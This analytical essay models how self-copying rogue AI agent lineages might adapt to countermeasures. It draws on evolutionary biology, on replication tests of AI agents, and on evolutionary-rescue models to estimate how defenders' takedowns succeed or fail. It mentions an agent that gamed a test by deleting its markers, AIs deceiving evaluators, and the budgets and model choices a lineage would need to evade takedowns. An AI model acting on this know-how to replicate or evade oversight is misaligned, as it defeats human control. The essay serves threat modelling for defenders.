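One market fined agents for wrong answers, and their average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. A second market instead charged agents for every token of output, and they came to use about half as many. Their accuracy, which this market neither rewarded nor punished, fell to 10% because working through a calculation takes tokens. A filter aimed at a single behaviour could likewise select for changes in other traits that defenders didn't expect.

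In the market with fines, fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt, so only about 19 new prompts per run were needed. Useful rewrites must have been common, and U must have been far higher than the one in a thousand assumed in the first row of the table. The figure is less impressive because the 20 starting prompts already differed from one another, and selection could act on those differences from the first round. The rewriting itself may also have favoured longer and more careful prompts. In a control group where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although that change was not statistically significant.

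Interference was also possible because each new prompt had only one parent. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, so any useful wording in the other 19 lines was lost.

The experiment shows that rapid adaptation can happen through changes to text alone, but the task made that easy. Sonnet could already do long multiplication when it worked step by step, so a prompt only had to get it to work that way. Getting past an unfamiliar defence may require something the model cannot do under any prompt, in which case rewriting prompts will not help.

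### Searching instead of waiting

In the market, each rewrite was a blind guess, and agents with bad rewrites went bankrupt. An agent could instead test several changes itself and pass on only the best. Lo and Zhao model how this affects the speed of adaptation. They change the environment so that a different behaviour becomes best, then count the generations until the population recovers 99% of the growth it lost. In their worked example, one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way.

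Under Darwinian evolution, individuals don't change their behaviour, so the population recovers only as the descendants of the rare well-adapted individual take over, which takes about 145 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passing on what they have learned. Recovery then takes 22 generations. Under agent-directed evolution, they first try a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half of it, and then learn as before, which cuts the time to 6.2 generations. The Darwinian time grows without limit as the well-adapted individual becomes rarer, but the other two times hardly change, because recovery no longer depends on that individual's descendants taking over.

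Trying more variants per generation and keeping the best helps less and less. If a single variant can close almost the whole gap, n variants add

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

to the rate at which the shortfall shrinks. For large n, this grows about as fast as 2 ln n. Ten thousand variants add roughly ten times as much as one. On harder problems there is a ceiling. Where no variant can close more than half the gap, as in the worked example, an unlimited number of them would not quite double the speed reached with one, and ten variants only bring the 6.2 generations down to 3.9.

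Search probably looks better in this model than it would in practice, because every variant moves in the right direction and an evaluator always picks the best one. The model also has no mutation, so the Darwinian population cannot produce the right behaviour if no member has it at the start.

Lo and Zhao also work out that when the evaluator is wrong, the agents approach the wrong behaviour, and more search only gets them there faster. In their example, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agents, got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on. A rogue lineage that tested its variants against a poor imitation of the real defences could likewise select for the wrong behaviour, and would find out only when defenders removed its copies.

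*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports a trial of its self-modifying system without the archive of earlier agents. The system always modified the latest agent and made very little progress on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. In another trial, the part that writes the modifications stayed fixed, and the system could not keep improving. The surviving copies in a branching rogue lineage would serve as a kind of archive, although each takedown would delete part of it.

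### Paying for variation

All of this uses computing time, which a lineage also needs for copying itself and, if it rents its machines, for earning the rent. Hintze built a simple version of this trade-off into his population of 100 models. Each model had the same computing budget, and whatever it did not use for its own training went to producing offspring.

Suppose a rogue lineage of 100 agents rents GPUs at $1.50 an hour and can earn $3 for an hour of paid work. The agents spend half their time earning the rent, which leaves the equivalent of 50 GPUs for copying and testing. If each attempt takes 54 minutes, testing an improvement from 33% to 50% takes about 245 GPU-hours, or five hours of the lineage's spare capacity. Testing an improvement from 33% to 37% takes about 5,800 GPU-hours, or nearly five days and $8,700 in rent. The GPU time needed rises roughly with the inverse square of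 the improvement, so a small lineage can practically test for large gains but not for small ones.

When new variants are tested through real copying attempts, the successful attempts leave copies, which partly offset the resources used. These attempts also expose the variants to defenders. Private tests avoid that exposure, but they produce no copies and may not simulate the real defences accurately.

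The computation needed to make a variant depends heavily on what has to change. A whole run of the prompt market involved 500 answers, or about 200,000 tokens in the version with fines. Even Anthropic's 15 linked TV boxes, at 0.39 tokens per second, could produce that much text in about six days. Training a new model takes far more computation. Hintze trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, on the original's output. This took two days on a rented data-centre GPU and cost $100 to $200. On standard benchmarks, the copy beat random guessing by only about a third as much as the original did. Hintze estimates that training a hundred better-taught copies would take one high-end consumer graphics card about four and a half years.

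A lineage that needs to conserve resources should test few variants when each test uses a lot of them. In Lo and Zhao's model, the best number of variants falls as each variant takes more resources and as the problem gets harder. With the numbers from their worked example, the best number per generation is three if each variant takes a tenth of the resources of a round of learning, and one if it takes the same amount. If only speed matters and tests can run side by side, an agent should instead try as many variants as it has machines for.

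## How much usable variety exists before any adaptation begins?

Variety that exists before a new pressure begins, which biologists call standing variation, can let a lineage adapt without waiting for a useful variant to arise. In the last section's example, a population of 1,000 agents waited 50 generations on average for a variant with a 10% advantage to arise and become established. If ten agents already carried that variant when the pressure began, there would be no wait. The variant would also be much less likely to die out by chance than if it had only one carrier. A single carrier founds a lasting line only about 18% of the time, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.82 to the tenth power, or 14%.

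### Resistance before exposure

When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because resistant bacteria have multiplied. Biologists once disagreed about how these bacteria became resistant. Some thought contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant. Others thought a few had mutated earlier and the virus only killed the rest.

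Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, compared many separate cultures of *E. coli* and settled whether its resistance to one virus came from contact with the virus or from earlier mutations. If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, so similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, a mutation just before the virus arrives leaves one or two resistant cells, while one that happens ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures should then have few survivors, and an occasional culture should have a huge number.

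They started each culture with 50 to 500 bacteria, so any resistant bacteria almost certainly arose during the experiment. To check the method, they took ten samples from a single culture, and these had a mean of 16.7 resistant bacteria and a variance of 15. In 87 separate cultures, the mean was 28.6 and the variance was 6,431. Twenty-nine of those cultures had no resistant bacteria, while four had more than 200. If each bacterium had survived or died independently by chance, even one culture without resistant bacteria would have been almost impossible with a mean of 28.6.

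The share of cultures with no resistant bacteria also gives the mutation rate. If cultures have *m* mutations on average, a share e^(−m) should have none. That share was a third, so *m* was 1.1. Each culture contained about 240 million bacteria, and Luria and Delbrück calculated a rate of about one mutation per 300 million divisions. In another experiment, the cultures held over a hundred times as many bacteria, enough to make resistance almost certain. All nine had resistant cells, about 5,400 each on average.

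Resistance can exist long before the pressure that makes it useful. In 2011, D'Costa and colleagues reported antibiotic resistance genes in 30,000-year-old permafrost.

Defenders could apply similar logic after taking down part of a rogue population. If the survivors belonged mostly to a few branches of the family tree, they probably inherited whatever protected them. Survivors scattered across the tree would suggest that they were lucky or that each found its own way to escape during the takedown. The results would be harder to interpret than with bacteria, because agents on one branch may all use the same cloud provider and agents on different branches may share notes.

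### How likely is a suitable variant to exist already?

In *Soft sweeps* (2005), Joachim Hermisson and Pleuni Pennings calculated the probability that a population adapts from standing variation, meaning genetic differences it already contains. Pennings's *Models of adaptation and speciation* (2007) uses malaria as an example. A change of one DNA letter gives the parasite partial resistance to the drug pyrimethamine. Resistance to a new malaria drug sometimes appears within a year, but it can take much longer or never appear.

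Much depends on what the variant cost its carriers before the pressure began. Suppose it lowered their growth by a fraction *d* before, and raises it by *s* afterwards. Mutation adds NU copies of this particular variant per generation and selection removes a fraction *d* of them, so their number settles at about NU/d. Each copy has a chance of about 2s of founding a lasting line. If the number of copies never varied, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − e^(−2NUs/d). But the number does vary, for the reason that Luria and Delbrück found: the copies come in families, so there are often none and occasionally many. Allowing for this lowers the chance to roughly

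1 − (1 + s/d)^(−2NU)

This simplified form of Hermisson and Pennings's result applies to large populations in which the variant is rare. The table uses an advantage of 10%.

| Cost before the pressure (d) | One new copy every ten generations (NU = 0.1) | One new copy per generation (NU = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 38% | 99% |
| 10% | 13% | 75% |

In the first column, a population without the variant would wait an average of 50 generations for it, while in the second, the variant is usually already present. Very large natural populations contain even more variation. According to *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, nearly every possible single-letter mutation exists somewhere among the world's fruit flies at any time, which blurs the distinction between standing and new variation.

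When several copies of a variant spread together, biologists call it a soft sweep. If a trait spread this way among rogue AIs, wiping out the most successful family would not remove it. Biologists disagree about how common soft sweeps are in nature. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* (Schrider and Kern, 2017) attributes most recent human adaptation to them. *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* (Harris, Sackman and Jensen, 2018) examined three studies, of humans, fruit flies and HIV, and found their methods prone to very high false-positive rates. The calculation above does not depend on this dispute, which is about how to infer past events from DNA.

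The amount of variety depends on how long the population has had to build it up. This takes about 1/d generations, where d is a variant's fitness disadvantage. For a disadvantage of 1%, that is 100 generations, or about four days if a generation takes 54 minutes and ten months if it takes three days. A lineage that starts from one agent and copies its files exactly has no variety. Any variety would have to come from several lineages with different founders, or from models and scaffolds that people have already published.

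### Two million models, but far fewer kinds

The supply of published models looks enormous. Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced their family trees. A typical tree starts with a company's base model. Other people then fine-tune it (train it further), quantize it (store its parameters less precisely to save memory) or combine it with other models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members over five generations. Thirteen of the base model's 18 direct descendants are quantized versions, and only two have descendants of their own.

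Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Developers evidently push their models in similar directions, such as from many languages towards English only, so a hundred fine-tuned models contain less variety than a hundred models changed independently would. But this comparison uses the models' labels and documentation, which cover things like licence, language and task, so it may overstate or understate how differently the models behave, including how they respond to a countermeasure.

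Download records also suggest that most of the catalogue adds little usable variety. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that over a million of 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many of the rest are not language models. In a sample of the most popular models, text generators made up about a fifth of downloads in 2025. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, about 1/66 as many as the model in Palisade's timed run, and would probably be useless as an agent.

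Only two families of open-weight models, Qwen and GLM, completed Palisade's or Anthropic's tests on their own. Both teams tested only a few models, so other families may be capable too, but the number of candidates is far below two million.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Longpre and colleagues use to measure market concentration, can show how much the variety among rogue agents depends on what a countermeasure targets. The index is the sum of the squared shares, and dividing 1 by it gives an effective number of kinds. Suppose 1,000 rogue agents each run a different fine-tuned model, and these models descend from five base models with shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. There are 1,000 kinds for a countermeasure that depends on the details of each fine-tuned model, but effectively only 3.5 for one that exploits a trait of the base model.

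### Which differences matter against which countermeasure?

A difference counts as usable variety only if it changes a copy's chance of surviving a particular countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | Differences that could matter | Differences that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking known model files | Any change to the file, even repackaging | Prompts and notes |
| Detecting typical agent behaviour | Model, prompts and tools | Repackaging |
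| Exploiting a weakness in the model | Base model, and perhaps fine-tuning | Where the copy runs |
| Patching the machines that agents break into | Ability to find another way in | Repackaging |
| Closing accounts or seizing machines | Where the copy runs and how it pays | The weights |

The third row is the most uncertain. If a weakness in a base model carries over to everything fine-tuned from it, one countermeasure could work against thousands of variants. But fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, so descendants do not keep every trait of their base. Testing one countermeasure against many descendants of the same base would show how much of the apparent variety is real. The studies of Hugging Face did not run this test.

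Agents also differ from bacteria in that identical copies can behave differently. Air and colleagues report that in Palisade's timed run, agents with the same weights and instructions got into three machines through three different kinds of weakness. Patching one weakness would not necessarily select for anything, because the same model could use another. The lineage would need new variants only once defenders had closed every way in that the model could find.

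In the last row, a copy survives mostly because of its location, which its own copies do not automatically inherit. They would inherit it if, for instance, their notes recommended a particular hosting company. A takedown at one company would then favour lineages whose notes recommended other companies, even if all the lineages ran the same model.

Scaffolds are hard to count because any edit to a prompt or tool makes a new one. For ten models, Air and colleagues used two existing agent programs, one they built, and 22 versions of the prompt. A lineage could produce that much variety in minutes, but many of the versions might look the same to a detector. A prompt that presents the task as research and one that presents it as a competition can lead to the same commands and the same large file transfer.

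### New releases as immigration

Useful variants can also reach a population from outside, as they do in biology when immigrants arrive. A rogue lineage would get them from newly released models. Some of the agents in Palisade's tests, most often Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes the site as a possible chokepoint for AI policy. Removing a model from it would slow new downloads but not affect existing copies.

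A single release can bring a large improvement. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better than its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, although the two have the same number of parameters and ran on the same type of GPU. The improvement in taking control of the target is too large to be explained by chance. The improvement in copying, from no working copies to four, might be chance, because if the two models were equally good at it, all four successes would still come from the newer one about 9% of the time.

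The more closely open models follow the best closed ones, the less time a lineage would wait for such a release. By early May 2026, an open model had matched GPT-5.4 (released in March) in Palisade's tests, but none had come near Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February). The comparison is loose because the closed models had to install a much larger set of weights than that open model did.

Suppose a useful open model is released every three months. Between releases, a lineage with a 54-minute generation would go through 2,400 generations, while one on TV boxes, with a three-day generation, would go through 30. With the 50-generation wait from the earlier example, the slower lineage would tend to get improvements from AI companies' new models before it could evolve its own.

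Adopting a newly released model would also be quicker than waiting for a variant to spread by reproduction, since every agent could install it at once. But the model has to fit the available hardware, and a lineage on hijacked household devices could not use the largest models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of newly created models is rising much faster than the average size of the models people download.

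An outside model is also not adapted to local conditions. Pennings gives the example of an island where tall plants do best, near a mainland where short ones do. Seeds from the mainland keep producing short plants on the island, although selection there works against them. AI companies select models for what their customers want, which includes general ability but not surviving a takedown. A lineage that switched to a new model would keep any resistance stored in its notes, prompts and code but lose any stored in its old weights. Defenders could download the same model on the day of its release and start looking for its weaknesses.

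## Does adaptation slow down as a lineage improves?

The calculations so far gave every useful variant the same 10% advantage, no matter how many improvements its carrier already had. If later improvements help less than earlier ones, a lineage that adapts quickly at first will slow down. The longest test of this uses bacteria that have evolved under the same conditions since 1987.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

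In Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, 12 populations of *E. coli* descend from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose. The bacteria grow back to their former numbers in about 6.6 generations, because 2 to the power 6.6 is about 100. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment.

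To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor, let both grow in the same flask, and count each type before and after. A harmless genetic marker makes one type's colonies red and the other's white. Fitness here is the ratio of their growth rates. At a fitness of 1.26, the evolved bacteria double 12.6 times while the ancestor doubles ten times, so each evolved cell leaves six times as many descendants.

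Twenty years earlier, a biologist might have expected such populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations, according to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski tested this idea by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of measurements. With *t* for the number of generations and *w* for average fitness relative to the ancestor, the curves are

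w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) gives two formulas for fitness over time. The first is a power law, in which fitness rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. The second is a hyperbola, in which fitness levels off at 1.70. The fitness values below are calculated from these formulas, not measured at those dates.

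| Generation | Time needed | Fitness by the power law | Fitness by the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 months | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 20,000 | 8 years | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 40,000 | 16 years | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 25 years | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| Eventual limit | | None | 1.70 |

According to the power law, the bacteria's fitness rose 26% in the first 2,000 generations but only 3.9% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, a rate about 60 times slower. After the early generations, fitness rises about 24% each time the number of generations grows tenfold. One such gain came between generations 6,000 and 60,000, and the next would take until generation 600,000, about 250 years after the experiment began.

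The two curves differ most in their predictions for later generations, so Lenski and colleagues ran over 1,100 more competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Nine of the 12 populations were suitable for the test, and all nine improved in both halves of the period. On average, fitness rose 5.1% over the 20,000 generations. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. This is further evidence against a fitness ceiling near the current level, though a much higher one could still exist. Even after millions more generations, the power law predicts growth rates that some bacteria already reach under ideal conditions.

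Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated the results using fitness per daily growth cycle instead of per generation and found the same long-term slowdown. But the change of measure altered the ranking of the populations at almost every date, as well as which population was fittest overall.

Higher fitness in these competitions does not mean a larger population. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria produce fewer but larger cells than their ancestor when the two are grown separately. Rogue agents that competed with each other for machines could likewise become much fitter without becoming more numerous, and defenders who only counted agents would not notice.

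### Why the gains shrink

A mutation often helps a fit organism less than it would help a less fit one. Biologists call this diminishing-returns epistasis, where "epistasis" means that a mutation's effect depends on which others are present. Khan and colleagues reported it in 2011, after studying the first five mutations to take over one of Lenski's populations. Lenski and colleagues note that many other evolution experiments show the same tendency.

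Suppose an agent's copying attempts succeed a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B's did in Palisade's tests, and each of three possible changes to its instructions would prevent half of the remaining failures. Whichever change came first would raise the success rate from 33% to 67%, doubling the number of copies. The same change would add only a quarter more copies if it came second and a tenth more if it came third. The success rate also can't exceed 100%, so Claude Opus 4.6, which left a working copy in 81% of its runs, could improve by less than a quarter on that measure.

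A variant with half the advantage of another adds half as much to fitness when it spreads and is about half as likely to become established. When useful variants are rare, halving their advantage therefore cuts the speed of adaptation to a quarter. When they are common and compete with each other, the loss is a little smaller. By Desai and Fisher's estimate, halving the advantage would slow the 10,000 agents in the earlier example from one 10% gain every 15 generations to the equivalent of one every 49 generations.

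According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a simple model with only clonal interference and diminishing returns produces a power law like the one in Lenski's experiment. Rearranging the fitted curve gives a speed of improvement proportional to w^(−10.5), where w is fitness relative to the ancestor. A population 26% fitter than the ancestor therefore improves 11 times more slowly than the ancestor did, and one 72% fitter improves 310 times more slowly.

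### Faster mutation and a new food source

Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's. These three were fitter than all of the other six every time fitness was measured, a result with about a 1% probability of occurring by chance. But the advantage was small for a 100-fold increase in mutation rate, since any two populations typically differed in fitness by only several per cent. Useful mutations compete with one another, and a higher mutation rate also produces more harmful ones.

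Another population improved less than diminishing returns would predict. It was at least 4% less fit than any of the other eight, so it should have had the most room to improve, but it gained only 2.5% over the last 20,000 generations, while the others gained 3.7% to 7.6%. A stretch of DNA that copies itself to new places had caused unusually many mutations in this population. Lenski and colleagues suspect that these mutations disrupted genes in ways that left fewer opportunities for small refinements, but they have not proved it. The improvements a lineage happens to make first can apparently reduce its ability to adapt later.

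The fitness curve does not show the largest change, which was one population's new ability to use citrate as food. Every flask contains citrate, but the ancestor could not use it under these conditions. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012) reports that one population began to use it after more than 31,000 generations. The citrate users then came to dominate that population. The researchers excluded that population from later fitness measurements because the usual competitions no longer gave meaningful results.

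*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) notes that after 30 years, still only one of the 12 populations had made this change. For a rogue lineage, the equivalent might be learning to use a type of machine that none of its ancestors could run on. A long period of small gains would not rule out such a jump, and the experiment gives little indication of when to expect one.

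### When the task changes

Lenski's bacteria faced the same task every day, and nobody tried to stop them. Some of a rogue agent's work would be similar, such as installing a model on a familiar type of machine. On such tasks, the lineage should make its largest gains early. But getting past defences is different because defenders can change the task.

A new countermeasure lowers the fitness of the agents it affects, which can make large improvements possible again. In the copying example, three changes raise the success rate from 33% to 92%, and a fourth would add only about 5% more copies. Suppose defenders then patch a common weakness and the rate drops back to 33%. Another change that prevents half of the new failures would roughly double the agents' copies. The agents would be adapting quickly again, but mainly recovering what they had lost. A fast response to a patch is therefore not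 evidence that patching made the lineage stronger, although an opponent that keeps changing may also speed up evolution in other ways.

The bacteria made their fastest progress in the first 2,000 generations. A lineage would take 75 days to go through that many generations at 54 minutes each, or 16 years at three days each. Agents might need far fewer, since one rewritten prompt can change more than one mutation does. If they needed as many, a defence updated every month or two would change again while the faster lineage was still making large gains.

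Long adaptation to fixed conditions can also make a lineage dependent on them. Leiby and colleagues found that in three other populations, the bacteria had come to need citrate for their best growth on glucose, even though they could not eat it. The citrate was in the liquid to bind metal ions. A rogue lineage that had spent a long time on one company's servers might come to rely on some detail of their setup. Defenders could then do the lineage a lot of damage by changing that detail, if they could identify it.

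### Why software lineages stall

Adaptation also slowed among the self-copying models in Hintze's study, but not always because their improvements were getting smaller. The populations that copied their weights with random changes stalled early because the copying code made up about 70% of the program text, so most changes that had any effect damaged that code.

The lineage that varied only its controls for the block-catching task avoided this problem, and its gains shrank as it approached a perfect score. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 80% in the first eight steps, but it took until step 41 to reach 90%, step 72 to reach 96% and step 107 to reach 100%. It was then handling all 80 test cases correctly, so its score could not rise further.

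Selection can also produce very large gains when a lineage carries something it does not need. Another of Hintze's lineages reproduced best when it copied itself accurately and with little computation. Over its run, the computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the lineage lost its attention layer, the component that relates different parts of a text to each other. It did not need this layer to output its own program.

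Abilities can decay when selection does not favour them. One lineage started with 100 stored facts, and nothing rewarded it for keeping them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and it could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. An agent that copies its files exactly would not lose knowledge this way. But if a rogue lineage varied, and the variants that copied fastest left the most descendants, it could get better at spreading while getting worse at working out how to get past a new defence.

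### When agents design their successors

Harris's mathematical theory covers a different case, in which AIs design their successors. Because an AI can make its successor very different from itself, Harris represents evolution as a branching tree of programs in which no design recurs. In the simplest example of falling fitness, each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than itself. Selection cannot stop the decline because there are no alternative successors.

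Long-run success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation. Suppose program A leaves three successors, and they and their descendants leave 1.5 each on average. Program B leaves only one successor, but it and its descendants leave two each. A's line is larger for the first four generations, but by the fifth it trails B's by about 15 to 16, and its share of the population then shrinks towards zero. A program with low fitness can therefore start the most successful line if it is good at designing successors.

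Harris proves that fitness converges on its maximum if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself exactly. Locked copies preserve the fitness the lineage has reached while other programs continue to search. Under a weaker condition, where each program needs only that minimum chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever.

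When both conditions hold, locked copies eventually make up almost the entire population. Something similar happened in the 12 populations in Hintze's study that survived by switching off their own mutations, but they stopped far short of a perfect score. Their small size is one likely reason. Harris's model tracks shares of a population, so programs that can still vary never disappear, however rare they become. In a population of 100, they can die out before any of them finds the best design.

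The theorem does not establish how quickly fitness improves, so it cannot show whether improvement would slow down. In one of Harris's examples, each new generation changes fitness by half as much as the last, and the best lineage approaches a fitness of 2 without reaching it. But the example assumes the shrinking changes, and fitness could jump suddenly in other trees.

Harris also considers AIs that gain fitness both from real ability and from deceiving human evaluators. If the two contributions add and evolve independently, the same conditions push both to their maximum. He suggests using objective tests to decide which AIs may reproduce, because deceiving evaluators would then bring no advantage. Defenders cannot impose such tests on a rogue lineage, and agents that looked like legitimate software would probably survive longer.

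The convergence result also requires each program's fitness to stay constant, but a new countermeasure could suddenly make the most successful design one of the worst.

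## How fast must conditions worsen to wipe out an adapting population?

When a new countermeasure pushes the common variant's net reproduction number below 1, the population dies out unless a variant that can still grow spreads in time. The biologists Gomulkiewicz and Holt named this evolutionary rescue in 1995 and studied it as a race between decline and adaptation, according to *Modeling evolutionary rescue* by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues. Conservationists hope for rescue in endangered species, while doctors and farmers try to prevent it in pathogens and pests, as defenders would in a rogue AI lineage.

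Conditions can worsen in one step, as when defenders start a takedown, or gradually, as when they tighten a filter every week. Biologists model the two cases differently.

### A sudden takedown

Suppose a takedown begins when a lineage has N agents, and the ordinary agents then decline by a fraction d in each generation. They keep making copies as they decline. Each new copy has a chance u of carrying a change that lets its line grow at a rate g despite the countermeasure. Nu such variants arise in the first generation, Nu(1 − d) in the second, Nu(1 − d)² in the third, and Nu/d in total by the time the ordinary agents are gone. Each has a chance of about 2g of founding a lasting line, by the same rule as for any new variant. The expected number of successes is therefore 2Nug/d, and the probability of at least one is

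P = 1 − e^(−2Nug/d)

*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) uses this approximation for rescue by new mutations. The table applies it to a lineage in which one new copy in 10,000 is resistant (u = 0.0001) and resistant lines grow by 10% per generation (g = 0.1). These inputs are invented, because nobody has measured them for rogue agents.

| Agents when the takedown begins | Chance of rescue if ordinary agents decline by 10% per generation | Chance of rescue if they decline by 50% |
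|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 4% |

The lineage's growth rate determines how much earlier defenders must act to reach the second row. A population that doubles every 54 minutes grows from 1,000 agents to 10,000 in three hours, while one that doubles every three days takes ten days.

The low figures in the table also depend on resistant variants being rare. At a 50% decline, defenders can keep the chance of rescue below 5% if they start before the population passes about 1,300 agents. A capable model rewriting its own prompts might make one new copy in a hundred resistant, and defenders would then have to start before the population passed 13.

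Because d measures decline per generation, the same defensive effort is less likely to wipe out a lineage that copies itself faster. Suppose defenders halve the number of ordinary agents every day, starting from 10,000. If a generation takes three days, the number falls by 87.5% per generation, and the chance of rescue is about 20%. If a generation takes 54 minutes, the number falls by only 2.6% per generation, and the chance of rescue is over 99.9%.

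The chance of rescue also depends on whether defenders delete copies or prevent them. Uecker and colleagues describe models that distinguish similarly between drugs that kill and drugs that slow reproduction. The formula fits deletion fairly well, because ordinary agents keep copying themselves and the occasional resistant copy survives while defenders delete most of the others. Preventing copies also prevents the resistant variants that would have appeared among them. For 10,000 agents declining by half, preventing copies instead of deleting them cuts the expected number of resistant variants from two to one and the chance of rescue from 33% to 18%. If all copying stopped at once, there would be no new variants.

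Resistant variants that already exist when the takedown begins add to the risk, since each has its own chance of about 2g. Five of them among the 10,000 agents would raise the risk from 33% to 75%. Orr and Unckless show that existing variants matter more than new ones when their share of the population exceeds u/d. A faster takedown lowers this threshold, so its outcome depends more on existing variants. With these numbers, the threshold is one agent in 1,000 for a 10% decline and one in 5,000 for a 50% decline.

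Catching a population while it is small does not always help. In *Surviving environmental change*, Tanaka and Wahl (2022) studied a variant that is slightly harmful before conditions change and essential afterwards. They found medium-sized populations can be more likely to die out than very small ones. In a small population, a slightly harmful trait can spread to every member by chance, whereas selection keeps it rare in a larger one. A rogue lineage founded by a single agent that happened to be resistant would be an extreme case, because all its exact copies would be resistant too, however early the takedown came.

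### How a rescue looks while it happens

A rescued population follows a U-shaped curve. It shrinks with its ordinary members and then grows with the resistant ones. Orr and Unckless calculate the average curve for populations that survive. When the rescue comes from a new variant, the low point falls after about

ln(2sN)/s generations

where s is the difference in growth between the resistant and ordinary variants, or g + d. For 10,000 agents with g and d both at 0.1, that is about 41 generations. By then roughly 300 agents remain, and about half of them are resistant. The population regains its original size after about 80 generations.

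With a 54-minute generation, the number of agents would fall by 97% in a day and a half, and defenders might reasonably conclude that the takedown was working. A day and a half later, the population would be back to 10,000, now almost all resistant. With a three-day generation, the fall would take four months and the recovery another four. In either case, counting agents gives defenders little warning of the recovery. They would learn more by testing whether the countermeasure still works on the surviving agents.

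Most resistant variants arise early, because the population is largest then and produces the most new variants. If the population shrinks by 10% per generation, half of the resistant variants arise in the first seven generations, or about six hours at 54 minutes per generation. If a takedown starts at that pace and speeds up a day later, most of the resistant variants will already have arisen.

*Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* (2017) compares how long populations last with and without a new mutation. It finds that evolution does little to delay extinction when it cannot prevent it, so a lineage that adapts too late gains little extra time.

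### When conditions worsen steadily

Biologists often model gradual change using a trait that varies continuously, such as body size, and has a best value that keeps moving. Selection pulls the population's average towards the best value, but the average always trails behind. If the best value moves too fast, the average falls so far behind that the population cannot replace itself. Lynch and Lande developed this approach in 1993, and Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) reviews both papers.

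A simplified version shows where the limit lies. Let the best value move a distance k per generation, and let the population's average trail it by L. The population grows at a rate r₀ when there is no lag, and at

r₀ − L²/(2V)

when there is one. V is large if conditions tolerate a poor fit and small if they do not. Selection moves the average by GL/V per generation, where G is the heritable variance in the trait. A population that is further behind therefore moves faster, and the lag settles at the point where the two speeds match, L = kV/G. Putting this lag into the growth rate and setting the result to zero gives the critical rate:

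k = G√(2r₀/V)

Measuring the trait in standard deviations of the population makes G equal to 1. If r₀ is 0.1 and V is 20, for example, the critical rate is a tenth of a standard deviation per generation.

| Movement of the best value per generation | Eventual lag | Growth rate at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 standard deviations | 1 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −0.3 |

A lineage with a 54-minute generation could keep up with a change of one standard deviation every nine hours, but one with a three-day generation would need 30 days. A filter that shifted by one standard deviation every two weeks would eventually wipe out the slower lineage but barely affect the faster one.

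Doubling the heritable variance doubles the critical rate, while doubling the growth rate raises it by only 41%. A lineage of exact copies has a variance of zero, so it cannot adapt to the change. Alexander and colleagues note that populations can also die out when change is slower than the critical rate, because of chance events and random swings in their surroundings.

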